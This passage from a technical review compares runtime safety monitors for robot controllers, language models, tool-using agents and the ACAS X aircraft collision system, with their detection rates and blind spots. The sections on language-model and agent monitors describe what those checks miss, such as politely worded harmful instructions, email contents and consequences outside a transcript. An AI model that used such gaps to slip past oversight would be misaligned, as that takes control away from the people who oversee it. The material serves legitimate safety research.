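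Accuracy hides the gap because safe cases outnumber failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show overheated wax. A probe that always outputs "safe" is right 90% of the time but removes none of the uncertainty. A probe that catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises ten false alarms removes 73% of the uncertainty, yet its accuracy is 98%, only eight points higher. If failures made up 1% of the images, the probe that always outputs "safe" would be 99% accurate.

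Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe cases and on failures, also reveals the problem. For the simulated vehicle, it was 0.738 with the ordinary camera and 0.966 with infrared. Mutual information also checks the probe's confidence, since the log loss penalises the probe much more for assigning a failure a probability of 0.01 than for assigning it 0.4.

The estimate is a lower bound on the information present, so a low value does not prove that the information is absent. A more flexible probe might extract more. The figures for wax also come from only four test runs, with 32 others used to fit the probe and four to adjust its probabilities.

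A high estimate is not enough for an early warning either. Once rice is on the table, an ordinary image shows the spill, so an image can be very informative about the present label but useless for predicting the next one. For prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues instead compare the world model's 16-step predictions with what happened. In their work on lossy encoders, Mootz and colleagues note that an information measure doesn't capture how the missing variable behaves over time, such as whether it dies out or keeps growing.

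### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

An infrared camera on every robot would close the gap in the wax experiment, but Kim and colleagues also built a third world model that needs the camera only during training. This model receives only ordinary images and is trained to reconstruct both the ordinary and the infrared image from its latent state.

| Wax filter | Lifted the pan | Infrared brightness when the filter took over |
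|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Ordinary camera, infrared in training | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
| Both cameras | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

With both cameras, the filter took over just before brightness reached the limit of 0.75. When infrared was available only in training, the filter took over much earlier on average, and the temperature at takeover varied widely.

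The training changed how the system responded to overheating but did not make overheating easier to detect. When measured with the probe, the new encoder removed only 15% of the uncertainty about the label, no better than before, because training cannot add temperature information to an ordinary image. But the model's 16-step predictions reached an F1 score of 0.943, compared with 0.986 with both cameras. This is consistent with the model having learned that lifting a pan makes overheating less likely, a rule the fallback controller can act on without an accurate temperature. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit came from a better latent state or from better predictions of how it changes.

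This remedy would be much less useful for a monitor that only warns, because the operator already knows how to lift a pan and needs the alarm to know when to lift it.

Other researchers train controllers on extra readings in similar ways. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) has its model reconstruct the simulator's true state instead of the camera image, on the grounds that this gives the encoder a stronger training signal. *PIGDreamer* (2025), a method for safe control with incomplete observations, reports a 136% gain in performance with 28% more training time. Both results concern controller performance, and better performance does not necessarily make an alarm more reliable. In the wax trials, the arm lifted the pan every time without a reliable estimate of how hot it was.

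### What calibration did for the rice bottle

For the rice task, Kim and colleagues changed the threshold but not the world model. They used conformal calibration on the 50 recorded spills so that the filter would let through at most 12% of spills. This set the threshold at the sixth-lowest predicted spill probability, so the filter had to intervene at a predicted risk of 24% with the touch model and just 2% with the image-only model.

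They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Filter | Poured from the full bottle | Poured from the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters missed spills at close to the intended rate. In the empty-bottle trials, where stopping the arm is a false alarm, the image-only filter stopped it 82% of the time and the filter with touch 40%. The image-only filter allowed pouring about equally often whether the bottle was full or empty, so it met its target mainly by stopping almost every pour. The arithmetic of calibration predicts that a filter set to catch failures that look like safe runs will also stop many safe runs.

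### Counting safe actions that resemble unsafe ones

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, by Mootz and colleagues, introduces a measure of this conservatism, called overlap, that a designer can compute before building a filter. Unlike the fiber defect, overlap requires only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe by their outcome.

A neural encoder gives almost every recorded image its own latent state, so exact matches are too rare to count. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states, and similar actions, into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. Here is a small example:

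| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain all ten unsafe actions and 50 of the 100 safe ones, so the overlap is 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must accept no unsafe actions has to refuse everything in B and C, including those 50 safe actions. It can accept every other cell, so the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse on these data is 50%. The same argument works for any table of counts.

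Most of the safe actions that the filter refuses are refused to catch the single unsafe action in B. A filter that is allowed to miss one unsafe action in ten can accept B and refuse only 20% of the safe actions.

The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. It is 1 if everything falls into one cell and 0 if every action has its own cell, so it is useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution but means little on its own. It also does not limit what a trained classifier can distinguish, because the classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

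### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues compared encoders in a simulated U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. The encoders receive two camera frames and the ball's position and velocity. Only the frames show the block. Each action is five pushes, and is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead.

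The three filters differ in how their encoders were trained. One filter uses the planner's own encoder, trained without safety labels. Another uses an encoder from a world model that was also trained to predict the labels. The last uses a separate encoder that was trained on the labels alone and does not affect the planner. Each filter has the same kind of small classifier, calibrated to miss 2% of unsafe actions.

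| Encoder | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Block collisions accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 0.96–0.97 | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained jointly with labels | 0.94–0.96 | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate | 0.44–0.46 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters meet the overall limit of about 2%. But the filter that uses the planner's encoder accepts 15.3% of the actions that are unsafe only because of the block, five times the rate with the separate encoder. The limit applies to the average over all collisions, which stays low because the ball's position and velocity help predict collisions with the walls.

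To check that the block was the cause, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action. Only the block's position differed, so the action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The planner's encoder gave the two scenes in each pair almost identical latent states, and the filter using that encoder rejected the action in both scenes for 484 pairs and accepted it in both for the other 116. The filter with the jointly trained encoder was correct in both scenes for 10% of the pairs, and the filter with the separate encoder was correct in both for 86%.

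The planner's training did not require its encoder to keep information about the block. Its world model follows the design of Toso and colleagues, whose training term preserves whatever the actions can influence, and no push moves the block. Adding the labels to the training changed little. Mootz and colleagues trained this version only once, with one weight on the labels, so a heavier weight might do better. In the cartpole experiments, a readout term with a weight of 10 did preserve the cart's position.

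The size of the groups of latent states does not explain the difference in overlap. With half as many groups, the overlap was at least 0.97 for the first two encoders in the table and 0.52 to 0.54 for the separate encoder. With twice as many, it was 0.78 to 0.86 for the first two and 0.37 for the separate encoder.

The refusal rates are harder to interpret, because the same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when given the true positions of the ball and the block, more than it did with the separate encoder. The true state contains everything relevant, so part of the separate encoder's advantage must come from presenting the information in a form that a small classifier can use. The advantage also depends on how many unsafe actions the filters may miss. When they may miss 20%, all three refuse about 4% of safe actions.

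Mootz and colleagues then let the planner run with each filter. The table gives goals reached as a share of the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and collisions as a share of all 150 episodes.

| Filter | Goals reached | Wall collisions | Block collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's own encoder | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained encoder | 32% | 0% | 1% |
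| Separate encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| True state | 74% | 3% | 0% |

The separate encoder prevented most collisions and let the ball reach as many goals as it did without a filter. But 7% of its episodes ended in a collision, compared with 4% and 1% for the other two encoders. Those two avoided collisions largely by stopping the ball, which left it short of the goal in more than 60% of episodes. The separate encoder also used a different classifier in this test, the one trained with it. The 2% limit did not strictly apply to any of the filters, because the calibration data came from random actions rather than the planner's.

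### Missing from the sensors or dropped by the encoder

A separate encoder can recover information that another encoder dropped, but only if the sensors recorded it. In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues used their failure labels in training the image-only encoder, and it still could not determine the temperature because ordinary images hold little information about it. The missing information has to come from a sensor that responds to heat or to something that reveals heat. The block, in contrast, was already in the planner's images, so no extra sensor was necessary.

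To test whether the encoder discarded the information or the sensors never captured it, a designer can train a new encoder on the same recordings using only the safety labels. If the new encoder separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones, the old encoder discarded the information. If it fails, the sensors are the more likely cause, although too little data or a poor network would produce the same result. Pairs of scenes that differ only in the suspected variable give a clearer answer when the designer can stage them.

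Training with extra sensors can help an encoder keep faint clues in the images, such as partly melted wax, and can teach the fallback controller which actions help, but it cannot create a clue that the images lack. Calibration limits missed failures whichever fault is present, but each missing variable makes the monitor refuse some safe actions.

When the information is in the images, adjusting an existing encoder is an alternative to training a new one. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built safety filters on encoders pretrained on large image collections. They either froze the encoder or let the safety training change it. Across six encoders and three simulated tasks, changing the encoder led to fewer violations than freezing it in 16 of 18 comparisons. With one encoder, a simulated car spent an average of 0.6 steps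 per run in collision, compared with 5.0 when the same encoder was frozen and 8.2 with no filter. On this task, filters built on four of the six frozen encoders did worse than no filter.

In a harder driving task, changing that same encoder reduced violations from 49 to 31 per run, but also cut the success rate from 44% to 26%. Changing the encoder also makes the existing world model useless, because that model learned to predict the old latent states.

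Recognising present danger was not enough to prevent violations in these tests either. On the harder driving task, a failure classifier built on one frozen encoder had a correlation of 0.92 with the simulator's ground truth, but the filter using that encoder reduced violations only from 61 to 58 per run. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that a value function is hard to learn from this encoder's output because it contains so many numbers. That would be an estimation error rather than a prediction gap.

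### One encoder for controller and monitor

A monitor that uses the controller's own latent state adds little computation because the encoder is already running, but both then lack any information the encoder drops. In the maze, the planner can push the ball towards a block that is missing from its latent state, and a filter on the same latent state cannot detect the problem. If the controller's encoder overlooks an obstacle in 10% of scenes, a monitor that shares the encoder will give no warning in any of them. A separate encoder with the same error rate and independent errors would reduce the scenes without a warning to 1%. Two encoders that learn from the same images will rarely have such independent errors, so the actual figure will usually be between 1% and 10%.

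Sharing also has an advantage, because some failures originate inside the controller. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a method for monitoring controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. MIND breaks the activity inside the controller's network into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. It names a feature after a fact, such as "gripper near the bowl", if that fact is true almost every time the feature is active, and keeps the name only if the match also holds on new runs.

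If the feature for closing the gripper becomes active while the one for being near the bowl stays off, the robot is about to close its gripper too early, and MIND can report this as an early decision to close. An outside observer would see only that the gripper missed the bowl, and could not tell whether the controller had misjudged the distance. On π0.5, one of the controllers tested, an alarm based on the named features had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for an alarm based on the raw activity, which raised twice as many false alarms. These results show that a controller's internal signals can reveal many of its failures, but the signals cannot reveal a failure that depends on a variable the network never represented.

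*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the monitor its own encoder. The monitor uses only the camera images and the instruction, so it works with any controller. After training on 52 labelled runs, it identified the current phase of a task with 93.1% accuracy. It was weaker at detecting failures, with an average precision of 46% (roughly, the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds). Another camera-based monitor reached 59% with the same labels. With 100 labelled runs, RoboMonitor's average precision rose to 72%. A system that used RoboMonitor to trigger recoveries completed 35 of 40 real packing trials, and the researchers saw no false triggers.

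Ajith and colleagues compared RoboMonitor with other models that interpret images and text, not with a monitor that shares the controller's encoder. The maze experiment therefore remains the most direct evidence for using a separate encoder, and it covers one simulated environment with one world model. A monitor with a separate encoder also still depends on the camera. Given ordinary images of the wax pan, RoboMonitor would have as little information about the temperature as the controller.

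## Tests on language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. This makes it a controller, and researchers can monitor it much as they monitor a robot. Each token is an action, the constraint rules out certain kinds of text, and the features are the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process the text. If the model is an agent, meaning it can also use software tools to send emails or edit files, its tool calls are actions too.

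The usual safety classifier scores existing text. The detection task in *ToolSafe* (2026) also covers the tool call that the agent is about to make, but only to classify whether that one call is unsafe. A value estimate predicts how safe the continuation will be. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that an answer is offensive after each of its four sentences, and gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the margin is 0.5 minus this probability, the margins are 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4, and the classifier raises an alarm after the fourth sentence. The safety value is the smallest margin still to come, which is −0.4 from the first sentence on, so an accurate estimate of it would raise the alarm three sentences earlier.

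### Predicting offensive answers

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) built such a monitor for five open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its features are the layer 20 activations for the latest token. An offensive-language classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, provides the labels by scoring the text up to each token. A small network learns the value from the models' own answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful content.

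One version, RL-BRT-Align, learns the discounted minimum margin with γ = 0.99, and the other, Sample-BRT-Align, learns the margin of the finished answer. The baselines are SAP, which fits a boundary around the activations of safe answers, and RE-Control, an earlier value estimate. The table shows the results for Llama2-7b.

| Monitor | Unsafe answers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100% | 99.5% |
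| RE-Control | 0% | 0% |
| Sample-BRT-Align | 96.0% | 16.1% |
| RL-BRT-Align | 98.5% | 25.0% |

SAP flagged almost every answer and RE-Control almost none, so different thresholds might have improved both. False alarms from the new monitors would also be a problem in deployment. The classifier marks 14% of Llama2-7b's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts as unsafe, so at the rates in the table, about 61% of RL-BRT-Align's alarms on those prompts would be false.

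The average warning that RL-BRT-Align gives is unknown. Karnik and Bansal state that it gives 7 to 10 tokens' warning, but the figures they report are average positions of the first correct alarm, counted from the start of the answer rather than back from the offensive word. These averages range from 7.4 to 12.3 tokens across the five models. An alarm at token 8 gives two tokens' warning of an insult at token 10 and 92 tokens' warning of one at token 100. In a printed example, the alarm comes before a character in the story insults a footballer, so the monitor can give some warning.

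The features may also be incomplete. When a model chooses a token, it uses stored results for all the earlier tokens, and this store grows with the text. The monitor keeps only one layer's activations for the latest token, and its theory assumes that the next activations depend only on the present ones. Two texts could therefore get the same value but continue differently. The theory also assumes that the model always picks the most likely token. If the model picks at random among likely tokens, as chatbots often do, the same text can lead to a safe answer or an unsafe one.

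### A budget for harmful text

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, limit a total instead of a minimum. A separate cost model scores the harmfulness of the text as it grows, and the discounted sum of these costs must stay within a budget of 10. Their system, InferenceGuard, tracks what is left:

remaining budget at the next token = (remaining budget − cost of this token) / γ

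With γ = 0.999, a token with a cost of 3 reduces the budget from 10 to about 7. InferenceGuard's critic receives the remaining budget along with the language model's hidden states and stored results, so it does not have to infer past costs from the activations. It learns from complete sampled answers to predict whether any budget will remain at the end. InferenceGuard generates up to 128 possible continuations of 32 tokens each, penalises those that the critic predicts will exceed the budget, keeps the best and repeats.

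| Method | Alpaca-7B: answers within budget | Beaver-7B-v3: answers within budget |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.5% | 75.9% |
| Search with the cost model | 88.1% | 99.7% |
| Search with the cost model and critic | 91.0% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from the search, which uses the cost model directly. The baselines were other search and steering methods, including RE-Control. On Alpaca-7B, the best of them kept 81.6% of answers within budget, but its answers were far less helpful. All these figures describe the complete system, so they don't show the critic's own detection rate, false alarms or lead time. With the critic, an answer from Alpaca-7B took 71 seconds instead of 1.1.

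"Almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem that assigns an infinite cost to every answer that exceeds the budget, so a strategy with a finite expected cost must have zero probability of producing one. The theorem applies to an optimal strategy, but InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty and a learned critic, and 9% of Alpaca-7B's answers still exceeded the budget. The argument also assumes that costs are never negative. This cost model may violate that assumption, since Beaver-7B-v3's answers had an average cost of about −2.9.

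The same cost model supplies the training labels, guides the search and scores the final answers. The 100% result therefore means that the cost model scored no answer as over budget. It isn't evidence about harms that the cost model doesn't detect.

### Labels from simulated consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from what happens after the model acts. Its guardrail, ReGuard, estimates the rescue value. ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, retrained so that its score for each possible next token is a safety value. It uses its own activations as features, so it can monitor another model without access to that model's internals.

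In the main test, a language model steers a simulated car by answering multiple-choice questions. Pandya and colleagues chose this task because they could compare ReGuard with a filter that receives the car's true position and heading; they don't propose that language models should drive cars. The other baselines in the table are general models that received instructions but no training for the task.

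| Filter | Runs that reached the goal | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 85.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 39.5% | 8% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 42% | 48% |

An action counts as unsafe here if the filter's own recovery attempt then fails, so the error rates are not strictly comparable between rows. ReGuard drives well but misses 44% of unsafe actions because it overestimates its ability to recover. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.99 for ReGuard, but that score is for predicting whether a state still has any safe action. ReGuard's text input includes the car's position, heading and distances to obstacles, and the car's speed is constant. This information is enough to identify unsafe actions, so the misses are due to estimation error.

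A second comparison shows why prediction matters. The researchers retrained LlamaGuard, a standard safety classifier, to recognise actions that cause a collision on the very next step. When the classifier stopped the car at each alarm, there were few collisions, but no more runs reached the goal than without it. The researchers then paired it with a recovery controller that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove for the whole run. The success rate still barely improved, because the alarms came too late for the controller to recover. The paper measures success, failure and intervention rates, but not how many steps before a collision the alarms came.

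In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the methods.

### Agents that use tools

An agent that calls tools can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. For example, it may find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link to that folder. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe each moment of a run by three features: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. They use rules to convert these features into one of five risk levels, the last of which is a violation. They then count how often agents move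 between levels in recorded runs and use the counts to calculate the probability of a violation within a few steps.

Researchers recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet and tested the monitor on 72 of them, 38 with a violation and 34 without.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
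| Language model judging with three steps of context | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift's average lead time was 3.7 steps, in runs that averaged 8.3 steps. But the kind of task may explain the whole result. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. The test set preserves these proportions. A rule that raised an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling run would therefore catch 36 of the 38 violations and raise four false alarms, the same as SafetyDrift. The monitor has a separate model for each kind of task, so the test doesn't show that the three features improve on knowing the kind of task alone.

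*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) learns its features. A separate recurrent network reads the task, the history and the proposed tool call, and predicts the next latent state. From this prediction, it estimates both the immediate hazard and the risk building up over the run. The training target for the accumulated risk is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, and shrinks exponentially for earlier steps, much like a discounted failure probability.

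DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs, but this figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds on safe runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. When DreamGuard ran alongside working agents, the safety rate was 72.9%, and the agents kept 90.4% of their task usefulness. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

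*NEXUS* (2026) combines fixed rules with a weighted sum of features that scores each planned tool call. On R-Judge, an agent safety benchmark, adding the weighted sum to the rules raised the F1 score only from 0.849 to 0.861. On another benchmark, AgentHarm, it made no difference.

### What the labels and activations leave out

Karnik and Bansal also tested their five models on UltraSafety, 3,000 prompts written as harmful instructions. The tweet classifier marked only 0.4% to 4% of the answers as unsafe. It recognises insults, so it misses politely worded instructions for a crime. Some of the answers it didn't mark may have been refusals, but its label can't distinguish a refusal from polite help. A value estimate trained on this label has the same limitation, even if it predicts the label accurately. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that other harms, including misinformation and encouragement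 of self-harm, need other labels.

Labels based on tool calls can miss what a message contains. In SafetyDrift, rules label 85% of steps from the tool's name and the file's sensitivity, and a language model labels the rest. Neither checks what an email contains, so an email with customers' names removed can get the same label as one with the raw data. The violation label is computed from the three features, so a test against that label can't reveal what they omit. *LCO* (2026) argues that general rules are hard to write because an action's safety depends so much on the task, the surroundings and the agent's reasoning. It uses language models as judges instead, but a judge that reads only the transcript can't detect consequences outside it.

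*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) states that a formal guarantee requires the chosen features and the action to capture all the information in the transcript about what happens next. A record containing only "delete", without the file's path, fails this condition because it doesn't distinguish deleting a temporary file from deleting a customer database.

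A transcript can omit relevant facts about the user. If two people ask in the same words how much paracetamol they can take, and one has liver disease but doesn't mention it, the activations are identical in both conversations. No value estimate based on those activations can distinguish the two cases, but asking the users about medical conditions might. Pandya and colleagues include the user's internal state in their definition of the world's state, and note that one latent state can correspond to several real states. A cautious guardrail would require all of those real states to be safe, but their main formulation assumes that each latent state corresponds to only one.

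Activations may also lack information that the text contains. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports a preliminary test that used a linear probe to read a simulated environment's hidden state from the activations of two Qwen2.5 agents. Without further training, the activations carried only part of that state, and only over short horizons. Training by reward taught the agents to do the immediate task but not to keep a running count. A rule such as "no more than three refunds per customer" depends on a count, so a designer might do better to supply the count directly, as InferenceGuard does with its budget.

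### Reading a value and showing that the model uses it

If a network can predict insults from a language model's activations, then the activations contain information about coming insults, but the model may not use this information to choose its words. The activations may only reflect that the text describes a quarrel, and quarrels often contain insults. The network can still serve as an alarm as long as this pattern holds.

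Showing that a language model uses the information behind the predicted risk requires an intervention. A researcher could change the activations slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted risk, then check whether the text changes more than it does after a random change of the same size. Karnik and Bansal intervene when the value falls below a threshold, by sampling many changes to the activations and applying the one that raises the value most. This made 54% to 85% of the previously offensive answers inoffensive, according to the same tweet classifier.

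For two of the five models, however, the permitted change was larger than the largest activation vector measured (100 against 80 for Qwen2-1.5B, and 120 against 117.5 for Falcon-7B), so steering could overwrite the activations completely. One steered answer from Llama2-7b asks the reader to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The limit for that model was only 120 against a maximum of 3,024, which more strongly suggests that it uses the value, although the maximum may come from an unusual token. The experiments compare this steering with SAP and RE-Control, not with random changes of equal size, so they don't show whether the models use the value.

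### The age of the models

These monitors read the activations of models released between 2023 (Alpaca-7B, Llama2-7b and Falcon-7B) and August 2025 (gpt-oss-20b). GPT-5, also released in August 2025, appears only as an untrained baseline for ReGuard. Dhodapkar and Pishori don't give the version of Claude Sonnet they used. None of the models identified by version is from 2026, so the detection rates may not carry over to current models. Reading activations requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can test these monitors only on models with published weights.

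Safer models also provide fewer failures to learn from. The tweet classifier marked only 2.1% of gpt-oss-20b's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts as unsafe, and Karnik and Bansal gave its unsafe examples a weight of 32 in training, compared with 2 for Llama2-7b.

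## Records from aircraft and hospitals

Value estimates have been applied to real decisions in aviation and medicine, but neither case involves monitoring a learned controller in service. ACAS X, a family of systems that warn of mid-air collisions, uses values that engineers computed from a model of air traffic, and its main version advises human pilots. The hospital estimates are learned, but researchers applied them to old patient records after doctors had made the decisions, so nobody received an alarm.

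### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Airliners have carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, since the 1990s. It projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and applies a large set of hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to TCAS, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table of expected future costs, one for each available manoeuvre in each state. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advice, such as to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns.

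The vertical table uses five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. That time summarises all the horizontal positions, headings and speeds, because the vertical advice cannot change them. The horizontal table keeps range, bearing, relative heading, both speeds and the previous advisory, and reduces the vertical situation to the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Without these summaries, the tables would have too many entries to compute.

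Dynamic programming fills in the table backwards from the moment when horizontal separation is lost. With k time steps left, Bellman's equation gives the cost of action a in state s, where s′ is the next state:

Jₖ(s,a) = c(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · [ min over a′ of Jₖ₋₁(s′,a′) ]

A collision has a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory has a smaller one. The probabilities allow for slow pilot responses and treat the intruder's manoeuvres as random accelerations.

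In this example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 1, and each time step under an advisory carries a penalty of 0.15. Our aircraft is at or above the intruder's altitude, and the two collide if they are level when no time is left. Without an advisory, the altitude gap has a 60% chance of staying the same, a 20% chance of widening by one altitude step, and a 20% chance of narrowing by one. Climbing adds one altitude step to the gap in every outcome.

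| Time steps left | Altitude gap | Cost of no advisory | Cost of climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The last row uses the lowest cost from each of the rows above it. Without an advisory, the expected cost is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.16. So with two steps left, waiting is slightly better than climbing, but if the gap is still 1 with one step left, climbing is better.

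ACAS X gives an advisory when some manoeuvre has a lower cost than doing nothing, so a high cost alone does not trigger one. Katz and colleagues plot a simplified table with a region just before a collision where the best action is no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending can prevent the crash. A monitor with a fixed threshold on the cost would raise an alarm there.

The sensors do not give the exact state, so ACAS X averages the costs over several possible states, weighted by their probability. Suppose one step remains, and our aircraft has a 70% probability of being one altitude step above the intruder and a 30% probability of being one step below. Climbing costs 0.15 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, an average of 0.33. Descending averages 0.57, and no advisory costs 0.20. The system therefore gives no advisory, although an advisory would be the best choice in either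 case if the exact state were known. Before choosing, ACAS X also adds costs for circumstances outside the table, for example to prevent descend advisories near the ground.

### Information missing in flight

The table's five variables do not include air traffic controllers' instructions. They can have the same values for a pilot who is climbing towards another aircraft and has been told to level off 1,000 feet below it as for a pilot who has no such instruction. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) identifies these level-offs as the main cause of operationally undesired advisories in Europe. A system that doesn't have the instruction must give some unnecessary advisories or wait until the climb slows.

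Sometimes an input is missing. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) describes the collision of a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet over Brazil in 2006, which killed all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder, the radio that reports an aircraft's altitude, had stopped working without its crew noticing. The Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, so a better cost table or threshold would not have produced an alert. ACAS Xa adds a warning to the pilot when the transponder unexpectedly goes into standby.

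When a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, the jet's TCAS worked as designed but issued no advisory to manoeuvre because of its altitude limits, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. Investigators concluded that ACAS Xa and the planned helicopter version could have significantly reduced the risk. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, wants the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to evaluate lower altitude limits for ACAS X and, if they are safe, to require airlines to retrofit the system. A better value estimate would not help at low altitudes where the system suppresses its advisories.

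### Flight tests and simulated traffic

The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The aircraft had to stay safely apart throughout, so these flights could not be used to measure how often the system prevents collisions, but they revealed several performance problems and provided data for correcting the simulator. ACAS Xa later flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation, which led to changes in its preliminary traffic alerts and its tracking of other aircraft. Katz and colleagues describe these changes but do not give rates of missed or unnecessary advisories.

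Mid-air collisions are too rare to measure in a flight trial. Airliners fly about 75 million hours a year and collide about once every 650 million hours, or about once every nine years. Developers therefore simulate encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, compared ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, based on more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer advisories. Its safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater when the pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% greater when one pilot did not.

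ACAS Xa performed worse than TCAS on some measures. It gave an advisory in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no resulting loss of safety. TCAS was slightly more effective when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. In 104 encounters, ACAS Xa failed to give a preliminary alert at least five seconds before its advisory, compared with 71 for TCAS. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa and explaining in pilot training that some very close encounters will produce no advisory.

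These are probably the most informative figures for ACAS Xa, but they depend on a standard model of how pilots respond and do not explicitly account for future changes in traffic. EUROCONTROL therefore also recommended monitoring the system in service.

That service record can only be short. Maggard (2023) reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, that no manufacturer had received or applied for certification of ACAS Xa equipment under the US standard. Europe approved its use in March 2025, but in April EUROCONTROL still considered it unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly there. The International Federation of Airworthiness says the system is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. Even if aircraft began using it soon after Maggard's presentation, about three years of use would be too little to show a change in the collision rate. Advisories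 can be studied sooner because they are more frequent than collisions and each one triggers an automatic radio report that regulators and researchers can collect.

Maggard also shows that the FAA classes a missing or incorrect advisory as a "hazardous" failure and a false one as "major", the next class down. An advisory that comes too late counts as missing. The earlier standard for TCAS mentioned only the loss of the whole function, not missing advisories.

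### Replacing the table with neural networks

The horizontal tables for ACAS Xu take up several gigabytes, more than typical aircraft computers can easily handle. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) replaced an early version with neural networks trained to reproduce its values. The networks use the same variables as the table, so any difference between their values and the table's is estimation error.

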